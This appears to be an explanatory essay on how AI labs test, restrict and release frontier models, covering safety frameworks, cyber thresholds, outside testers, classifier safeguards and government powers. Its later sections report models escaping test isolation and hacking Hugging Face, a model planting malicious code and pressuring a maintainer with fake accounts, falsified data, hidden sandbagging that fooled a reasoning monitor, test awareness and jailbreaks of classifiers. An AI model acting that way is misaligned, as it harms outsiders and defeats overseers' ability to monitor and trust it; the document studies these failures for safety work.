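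Some people suspect that labs withhold models as a form of advertising, because calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is powerful. Academics suspected OpenAI of this over GPT-2. Axios points out that selective access also let Anthropic and OpenAI profit from their hacking models while keeping them from criminals, at a time when both companies were considering selling shares to the public. The suspicion is a good reason to rely on outside tests such as AISI's, but it does not show that the danger is false. Early release is usually more profitable than selective access, because the lab can sell to everyone.

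Competition is a more practical problem. A lab that holds back gives its rivals a chance to win the customers it turned away, and demand for an unrestricted alternative may shorten the lead. Z.ai still delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At the invented rate of 200 fixes a month, two weeks is enough to fix about 100 of the flaws, or 2%.

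### The case for releasing early in small steps

OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment has four premises:

1. A laboratory cannot foresee all of a model's effects.
2. Small steps produce small and informative failures.
3. The lessons carry over to the next model.
4. The lab can undo its mistakes.

Good evidence shows that testing misses some failures. OpenAI's tests missed the ones that made it pause staff access to its long-running model. OpenAI then used those failures to build new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions, and concluded that the episode reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

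However, OpenAI learned all this from limited internal use, so the episode supports a restricted preview as much as an early wide release. A wider release exposes a model to more varied uses. Some GPT-3 customers used it to send spam for dubious medical products, which OpenAI's own staff would probably not have done.

Whether failures stay small depends on how much more capable each model is than the last. OpenAI considers it an advantage for safety that models have become more useful at a steady pace. The jumps that AISI saw in April 2026 count against this view, since one dangerous ability can increase sharply even when a lab releases models every few weeks. People also can't learn from a failure until they find out about it. They notice when a chatbot gives absurd advice, but an attacker who finds a flaw with a model's help has good reason to keep quiet.

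OpenAI itself calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for the next one. Lessons about people probably last longer than lessons about a model's behaviour. Spammers will want much the same things from next year's model, but studying a chatbot that answers one question at a time could not have taught OpenAI how a model behaves when it works alone for hours. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called OpenAI's document strong given its assumptions, but strongly disagreed with several of them.

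The last premise is only partly true of hosted models. Withdrawing a model does not return stolen data or destroy an exploit somebody wrote with it. Iterative deployment is therefore much better suited to common, visible and limited harms, such as spam, than to a rare attack on a power grid.

OpenAI says that if a model's risks became unacceptable even relative to its benefits, it might limit the model to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. The harder disagreement is over the burden of proof. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thinks the company's account favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reports. Such evidence is hard to get before a release, particularly if the whole case for releasing a model is that its effects cannot be predicted from tests.

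Early release also faces the ethical objection that it turns users into test subjects who never agreed to take part. Users do accept a lab's terms, and most companies learn from their customers' problems. This partly answers the objection for someone who gets a bad answer from a chatbot and can stop using it, but not for someone who receives a scam email written with the model, because that person accepted no terms and cannot opt out. Employees and invited testers know they are using an unproven model, so a lab has an ethical as well as a practical reason to look for the worst failures with them first.

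## Tests before launch and the thresholds they serve

Because a lab can't directly test whether a model would help someone start an epidemic or shut down a power grid, it tests the model on safer tasks that require some of the same abilities. It then uses the results to decide what protections the model needs and who may have access to it.

### From a threat to a decision

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows each step of this process for biology. (A system card is a lab's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards at launch.) OpenAI starts from a threat scenario in which a person with little training tries to make a known pathogen. It thinks the person's main obstacle is a lack of practical laboratory skill, particularly knowing what to do when an experiment goes wrong.

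OpenAI derives a capability threshold from the scenario. This is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the company will require stronger protections. A model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats.

As a proxy for the threshold, OpenAI gives the model four sets of questions about laboratory work and compares its scores with those of scientists. On 322 virology questions, for example, OpenAI set the mark at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored, and Astra scored 56%.

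Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do in a test. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that elicitation failed. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical know-how, below the 80% mark, but it had refused to answer some of them fully, as OpenAI trains it to do. Counting those refusals as correct raises the score to 90%. For the most dangerous abilities, OpenAI also tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is meant not to refuse.

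Labs sometimes neglect this work. Anthropic (2026) admits in its public safety policy log that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

The last step is a judgement. Astra passed the mark on three of the four tests, but OpenAI thinks two of the tests may have become so easy that they no longer separate strong models. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High, which meant it needed safeguards before release.

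Tests like these are most informative when a model fails them, because a model that can't correct a flawed procedure on paper probably can't guide a novice through a real one. A model that passes may or may not be able to do so, and trials with people in laboratories come closer to answering that question.

The next threshold up, "Critical", covers helping an expert create a new kind of threat. Its marks are less certain. OpenAI set several of the four provisionally, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all four. OpenAI also retired an older test, partly because some versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test's software how many of the answers were correct.

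### Three safety frameworks

Labs set out their thresholds, and what happens if a model crosses them, in documents usually called safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of a dozen companies and finds that only eight include conditions for halting development.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 |
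| What follows from a dangerous ability | A public account of the risk and the safeguards | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | A documented safety case before broad release |
| Who decides | Management; a trust can request outside review | Management, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| Room for exceptions | Pausing is largely at the company's discretion | Requirements may change if a rival releases a risky model without comparable safeguards | The company judges which risks are acceptable |

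Anthropic's policy has changed the most. In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to move to a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had promised to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time.

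Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version begins with recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic's own duties are mainly to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports. In April Anthropic added that it remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it. This is much weaker than a promise to pause, because Anthropic would have that freedom without the policy.

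The rewrite did bring in more outside scrutiny. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and the Trust must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also made its threshold for AI research more exact. AI must now double the rate of progress in AI abilities, so that two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace happen in one, and doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough.

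OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder, a Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, but management makes the final decision. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* highlights a clause that lets OpenAI change its standards in response to rivals. OpenAI has said it would announce any such change publicly, but the clause still lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards.

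*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the same version, found it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would require from its safeguards. It is also disputed who does the assessing. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added a new kind, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains. According to ConductAtlas, which follows changes in companies' terms, the central rule is that an internal body must approve a safety case (a documented argument that the model is safe enough) before broad deployment. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but finds that the governance section is thin and that the whole framework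 still relies on internal judgement.

That criticism applies to all three companies. Each one writes the thresholds, chooses the tests, interprets the results and profits if the model goes on sale. Some governments have based laws on these frameworks, but whether a threshold works still depends mainly on how honestly a company applies it when doing so is expensive. In August 2026, OpenAI had to choose whether to apply its threshold honestly despite the expense.

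### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find flaws unknown to the software's makers in "many hardened real-world critical systems" (those with extra defences) and build working attacks on them at every level of severity. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

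In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI believed that it had. Astra was well ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests by both OpenAI and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
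|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Exploit software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench (public) | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete a long attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

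Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser flaws into attacks, but this was one of the least reliable results. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol, and it found and used two unreported flaws. On ExploitGym, a harder benchmark, it scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

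Benchmarks alone could not show whether Astra could attack hardened systems without human help, as the definition required. OpenAI's security experts therefore had it attack real software in a laboratory, and intervened only for safety and to check results. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

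This is strong evidence of ability, though the definition refers to "many" systems and OpenAI describes complete attacks on only two. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI applied the label even though it could have cited these limits as a reason not to.

Ordinary customers can use little of this ability. Under standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a program demonstrating a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, the verified access for defensive work, it completed 92%. On tasks that imitate an attacker in an authorised test, its completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9% with Blue. Even with Blue, it fully completed only 3.5% of more advanced requests.

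The 2.4% measures how well the safeguards handle direct requests. Attackers will try jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. The test covered only the model itself, so the remaining 8.5% would still have to get past OpenAI's other filters.

The finding affected Astra's development before it affected customers, because the Critical threshold requires safeguards during development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, encrypted saved copies of the model and used software tools to monitor everything the model did. The company had already stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and it held back its largest training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

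At launch, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced security skills to vetted users. It also extended its internal monitoring to customer use, so a second system checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause a task. OpenAI expected this to interrupt some legitimate work.

OpenAI had already trained Astra and was using it internally when it discovered that the model might need protections designed for its development. This is a weakness in the framework. A lab can only avoid it by predicting a model's abilities before training, or by applying the strictest protections to every large model from the start.

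### When a lab cannot rule out a threshold

In May 2025, Anthropic set a precedent for OpenAI's announcement of 7 August by releasing Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make such weapons, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model.

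This rule makes sense when mistakes in one direction are much worse than in the other. If Opus 4 was harmless, the protections wasted some of Anthropic's computing power and frustrated some biologists, but waiting for proof that it was dangerous could have meant waiting for an attack. The rule also suits tests that are most informative when models fail them, because once a lab's models pass every test, the lab can no longer use those tests to show that the models are safe.

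A lab still has to decide how much doubt is enough to trigger protections. With Claude Opus 4, Anthropic applied them because of doubt. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. This response was reasonable, but nobody could have predicted it from the test results.

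By autumn 2026 Anthropic was treating its models as having reached the lower of its two biology thresholds, which concerns known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one, which concerns novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a step change in advance.

Astra's results partly support that doubt. On a test of predicting which modified viruses will assemble properly, it scored 0.528, almost the same as Sol's 0.529, but in the same generation the number of Sandbox Bench challenges solved rose from one to ten. Anyone looking only at biology would have thought that progress had stalled. The next sudden gain may not be in security again. A lab that tests each model just before launch would probably notice a jump if it was testing for the right ability, but it would have no time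 to prepare.

### What outside testers can check

Outside testers can catch mistakes that a lab has missed or would prefer not to find. They can also check a lab's claims, as AISI did for Mythos Preview. AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack. One range imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to capture. Mythos Preview was the first model to capture it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

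The result supported Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable, and it came from a body with no commercial interest in the model. But the network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so a well-guarded company would be harder to attack.

How much testers can learn depends on what access they get and for how long. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage by AI systems, had three days with a nearly final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning at high volume on two of those days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Apollo did not treat Astra's low rates as substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time.

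AISI also ran out of time before it could finish testing Astra as an agent. It found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but without the full tests, AISI made no claim about whether Astra would actually escape detection. METR had better conditions earlier in the year, when one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring.

None of these testers is fully independent of the labs. AISI is a government body and does not need a lab's fees, but it does need access, which labs grant under agreements with governments. Private testers also need access, and often the labs' business. Four companies tried to jailbreak Astra and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. All four had longstanding relationships with OpenAI. They are better at the work because they know the safeguards and could see which layer had blocked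 an attempt, but they also have an interest in keeping those relationships.

OpenAI published unwelcome findings from both AISI and Apollo in Astra's system card, but readers cannot tell which tests these outside groups would have run with another month. Anthropic's rule that a trust must approve its reviewers partly addresses this problem, because the lab no longer has the only say over who examines it, but the rule does not give a reviewer with three days any more time.

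### Evaluation awareness

Apollo's second reason for caution was that Astra's written reasoning, when the model worked at its highest effort, showed in 50.6% of samples that it suspected a test. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, may change how it behaves.

If a new model recognises tests more often than its predecessor, it can appear safer without being safer. In a hypothetical case, both models break rules in 10% of the tasks they take to be real and in none that they recognise as tests. If the older model never recognises a test, testers will measure a rate of 10%. If the newer one recognises half the tests, they will measure 5%.

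OpenAI tried to check whether something like this explained Astra's good results. It had both Sol and Astra redo the last step of 54,218 programming tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. Astra's actions drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol and under 1% in the original work. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such awareness, Astra still drew about 57% fewer flags than Sol, so the awareness Astra wrote down doesn't explain its improvement.

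It is harder to rule out awareness that Astra did not write down, and Astra can do much more than Sol without writing anything down. AISI gave both models mathematics problems to answer without writing out their reasoning. Sol solved about half of the problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra solved about half of those that take 31 minutes, though AISI warned that the model might have seen some of the problems before.

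Astra can also shape the reasoning it does write. In one experiment, OpenAI told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret. There is no sign that Astra does this without being told to, but the experiment weakens any argument that a model is safe because it scored badly on a dangerous task.

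OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognizing when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. In AISI's tests, newer Claude models attacked outside targets less often than older ones and more often wrote that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether the models became better behaved or better at spotting tests.

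Labs can respond by making tests more realistic, as OpenAI did by reusing its staff's real work. But the most realistic test of a dangerous ability uses real tools and a real network.

### When a test harms outsiders

Two tests in the summer of 2026 affected uninvolved people. In the first, OpenAI measured its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards, because full safeguards would have hidden part of that ability. While working on very difficult ExploitGym problems, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had instructed them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Astra was not one of the models involved.

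OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach, but the test had to run without them. Good elicitation requires a capable model, few restrictions and a hard goal, and a model is also most likely to do damage under these conditions.

OpenAI changed both its systems and its tests. It now isolates risky work so that a single breach should not open a path to the internet. It had focused its monitoring mainly on the training and internal uses it considered riskiest. It now also monitors all trial-and-error training and all evaluations in which a model at Sol's level or above uses tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the most urgent kind is false, they are expected to stop the work. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

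OpenAI also based a test on the incident. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym problems and placed a tempting but forbidden target nearby. Sol, without its usual safeguards, made a serious attempt on that target in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI warned that the test covers only two planted targets and provides little evidence about other situations.

OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November it published a further account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now trains models offline and can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

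The second incident happened in July during a test at AISI, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how AISI later replayed the scenario to find out why. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. A test that only asks a model what it thinks of an action would have missed the problem.

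AISI tested Astra for similar behaviour in a simulation where other AI models simulated the internet, so Astra could not reach any real project. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but Astra also detected some of the simulation's mistakes, and AISI could not tell how much its suspicion that nothing was real had affected its behaviour.

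## The safeguards that allow a general release

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said it hoped to offer equally capable models to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. On 9 June Anthropic announced that the safeguards were ready and released one new model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the organisations in Project Glasswing.

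### One model, two products

Fable 5 has classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for the Glasswing partners, and it planned a version for selected biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. Vetted users would therefore get only the restricted abilities that their work required.

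This design let Anthropic sell its best model to the public without training a weaker one. Anthropic can also widen or narrow access later by changing only the classifiers. The drawback is that the public product still has the dangerous abilities, so anyone who gets past all of Fable 5's classifiers can use everything Mythos 5 can do. Moonshot instead tried to keep knowledge of cyberattacks out of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

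### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes how the cyber safeguards work. In the Claude app, a request goes through up to four steps:

1. **Screening.** A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text), checks all traffic.
2. **Classification.** If the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a separate language model trained to recognise harmful exchanges and jailbreaks. The system combines the two verdicts to decide whether to block Fable 5 from answering.
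3. **Fallback.** The system sends a blocked request to Anthropic's latest Opus model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch.
4. **Notice.** The app tells the user which model handled the request.

Developers who use the API get no fallback by default. The system blocks a flagged request and returns a reason, and developers can arrange a fallback themselves or have Anthropic's servers provide one. A company that runs Fable 5 unattended needs to plan for this, or a false positive could halt a long job.

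Fallback works because Opus 4.8 is a good general assistant but much worse at hacking than Mythos 5. In a test of exploiting known flaws in Firefox, Mythos 5 produced a working attack in 88.4% of trials without safeguards, and Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. Someone who asks a harmless question about network security will probably get a useful answer from either model. With fallback, a false positive therefore usually lowers the quality of the user's answer, instead of leaving them with no answer as a refusal would.

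Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 helps attackers no more than Opus 4.8 does, but this holds only if the classifiers flag the attack. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. A real attacker would also try to avoid being flagged.

### The safety margin

Some harmless requests look almost the same as harmful ones. For example, scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and someone developing a weapon could ask for help growing the same pathogen and claim to be making a vaccine.

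Anthropic blocks more requests than it considers dangerous. Its classifiers flag clearly harmful requests and dual-use ones, which could serve harmful or legitimate purposes. They also flag a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

The margin for biology was very wide at launch, and Fable 5 passed almost all biology questions to Opus. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

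The margin also limits the damage when someone bypasses the classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the bypass that led to the US government's restrictions in June unlocked only routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked as a precaution.

Anthropic counts a flagged request as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to flag it, which leaves out much of the inconvenience to honest users. If a virologist working on a vaccine gets an answer from Opus, that doesn't count, because Anthropic intends to block dual-use virology.

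### What the launch figures leave out

Anthropic said that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) points out that this includes correct blocks, so false positives must have affected fewer sessions. But the average covers all users, most of whom seldom ask about hacking or biology. A biologist could have triggered the classifiers in nearly every session. The figure also does not measure how many harmful requests got through.

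Anthropic also reported that over 1,000 hours of work in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most or all harmful tasks of a given type. The hours are an estimate based on about 100,000 attempts. A thousand hours is 25 weeks of full-time work for one person, which is little compared with the time thousands of attackers could spend on a popular model.

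Most of that effort wasn't aimed at Fable 5. The public contest used Opus 4.8 with the same classifier and a similar probe, and it produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, fairly simple task. A private contest on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Participants had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks.

AISI got further, and within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that made Fable 5 answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a complete one. AISI was still working on this when Anthropic released the model. It warned against using the time it had spent to compare Fable 5 with other models, because it had needed to adapt its methods to longer tasks.

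Another outside tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and got no harmful answers. This is compatible with AISI's result, because the classifiers stopped techniques that were already public, but experts could find a new one for single questions within hours.

Fable 5 was still a clear improvement on earlier models. Anthropic had an automated attacker try to get Claude models to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

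Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be unbreakable. AISI had made partial progress in about three days. The case for a general release therefore depends both on how hard it is to create a jailbreak and on how quickly Anthropic can find and fix one.

### Why most flagged sessions are harmless

Like OpenAI's detector for GPT-2's text, misuse classifiers produce mostly false flags when the target is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of those and also flags 5% of the rest would flag 99 malicious sessions and 49,995 harmless ones.

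The safeguard will catch 99 of the 100 malicious sessions, but it will also flag 5% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 49,995. Only about 0.2% of the 50,094 flagged sessions, or roughly one in 500, are malicious.

A flag is therefore weak evidence against the person who triggered it, and closing accounts after a single flag would punish hundreds of honest users for each malicious one. Reviewing every flagged session by hand is also impractical, because at five minutes each it would take one person about two years. Fallback works well when most flagged users are honest, because it is mild and the system can apply it automatically.

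The example also shows that the overall fallback rate is a poor measure of safety. If the classifier caught only half of the malicious sessions, it would flag 50,045 sessions instead of 50,094. Both are about 5% of the total, but the worse classifier would miss 50 malicious sessions instead of one.

### Loosening the safeguards

On 7 August Anthropic announced that a new biology classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now help more people understand their symptoms, interpret lab results or study biology, and help doctors with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology, molecular design and professional drug development still went to an Opus model.

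Anthropic says it built a classifier that is better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Such a classifier can block fewer harmless requests without missing more harmful ones, whereas making the old classifier less sensitive would probably have let more harmful requests through. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what to block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples.

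Anthropic loosened the cyber safeguards on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. It told programmers using Claude Code, its coding tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the drop came from a rule change that let everyone use the model to find vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic still blocked requests to write exploits or to find flaws in compiled programs, which attackers often have to work from because they lack the source code.

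Choosing a fallback gets harder because Opus models are improving too. By September, Fable 5.1 was sending biology requests to the newer Opus 5 but cyber requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic may have kept the older model for cyber requests because Opus 5 produced a working attack in 52.4% of trials on the Firefox test, six times the rate of Opus 4.8.

Customers had been asking for looser safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that answering such complaints could become a standard part of launching a model. Users complain when a classifier blocks their work, but they can't report missed attacks they don't know about, so a lab under commercial pressure needs a separate way to check that it has not started to miss more harmful requests.

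The lab in the invented example could not detect the problem by counting fallbacks. Suppose its new classifier cuts false flags by 85% and catches either as many malicious sessions as before or slightly fewer.

| Classifier | Harmless sessions flagged | Malicious sessions missed | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, catches 99% | 49,995 | 1 | 50,094 |
| Loosened, still catches 99% | 7,499 | 1 | 7,598 |
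| Loosened, catches 90% | 7,499 | 10 | 7,589 |

The loosened classifiers flag almost the same number of sessions, but the less accurate one misses ten times as many malicious ones.

The public evidence for biology is thin. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It gives no figure for the harmful requests that the old and new versions missed.

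The evidence for cybersecurity is better. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the new safeguards got the top score on a set of harmful examples while blocking less defensive work than before. They also resisted Anthropic's automated attacker about as well as Fable 5's safeguards had. The security company Gray Swan tried to get answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and got useful information on only two, both dual-use.

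Another team, from Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. It produced a working exploit in four sessions, but only with a lot of manual work and help from outside Fable 5.1. These results suggest that the looser cyber safeguards did not make the kinds of attacks tested much easier.

A lab can also search real conversations for harmful requests that its classifiers missed. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse after answering. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those it ranked as high priority. These percentages exclude any misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

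Since June, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found. Some of it may have been unrelated to hacking or biology, but it shows why a lab shouldn't assume there is no misuse just because no alarms went off. Anthropic could use the same method to compare missed biology requests before and after 7 August. Without such a comparison, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that missed requests did not increase.

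### The hidden safeguard

At launch, Fable 5 had one safeguard that took effect without notifying users. It applied to requests about developing the most advanced language models, including designing AI chips or building the systems that train a model. Anthropic was worried about speeding up rivals that might not have comparable safeguards.

The system card originally said that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or using a lightly retrained version. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

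Developers noticed the passage within hours. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) describes the practical problem for its author, who runs a small travel app and had trained some of its AI components himself. If Claude gave him bad advice on them, he could not tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had taken effect.

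Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, said the policy strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Goldman (2026) reports both reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

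Anthropic apologised on 10 June, the day after the launch, and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It changed the safeguard so that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus, as flagged hacking and biology requests already did. This solved Ready's problem but did not address Howard's objection, because Anthropic kept the restriction. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this work, but called hiding the restriction a serious mistake.

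One advantage of hiding a safeguard is that attackers can't use repeated notices, which could help them work out which requests trigger it. But this applies equally to hacking and biology, where misuse could do more immediate harm, and Anthropic notified users there from the start.

Secretly weakening answers also does a lot of harm when most flags are wrong. An honest user may waste days on a weakened answer, whereas a notice would let them rephrase the question, switch to another model or report the mistake, which helps the lab improve its classifier. Researchers who test the public model could also underestimate its ability to speed up AI development, one of the abilities that safety frameworks are supposed to track.

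If a safeguard replaces or weakens an answer, the lab should tell the user at the time. It can do this without revealing the details of its classifiers. A lab has less need to announce a check such as self-assessment each time it runs, because the check comes after the answer and doesn't change it. Anthropic disclosed its hidden safeguard in a 319-page system card, but this did not help users recognise a weakened answer.

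## When governments decide on a release

In June 2026 the US government set up a voluntary system for testing AI models before release, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and asked OpenAI to limit one of its models to approved customers. Laws in Europe and California already required labs to document new models and report serious incidents. These four powers have different legal bases.

| Power | Example | Legal basis |
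|---|---|---|
| Testing a model early | Agreements with a US testing centre; the executive order of 2 June 2026 | The lab's consent |
| Ordering a withdrawal | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export controls |
| Approving customers | GPT-5.6 | A request, which the lab accepted |
| Requiring a lab to publish or report | The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Legislation |

### Early testing

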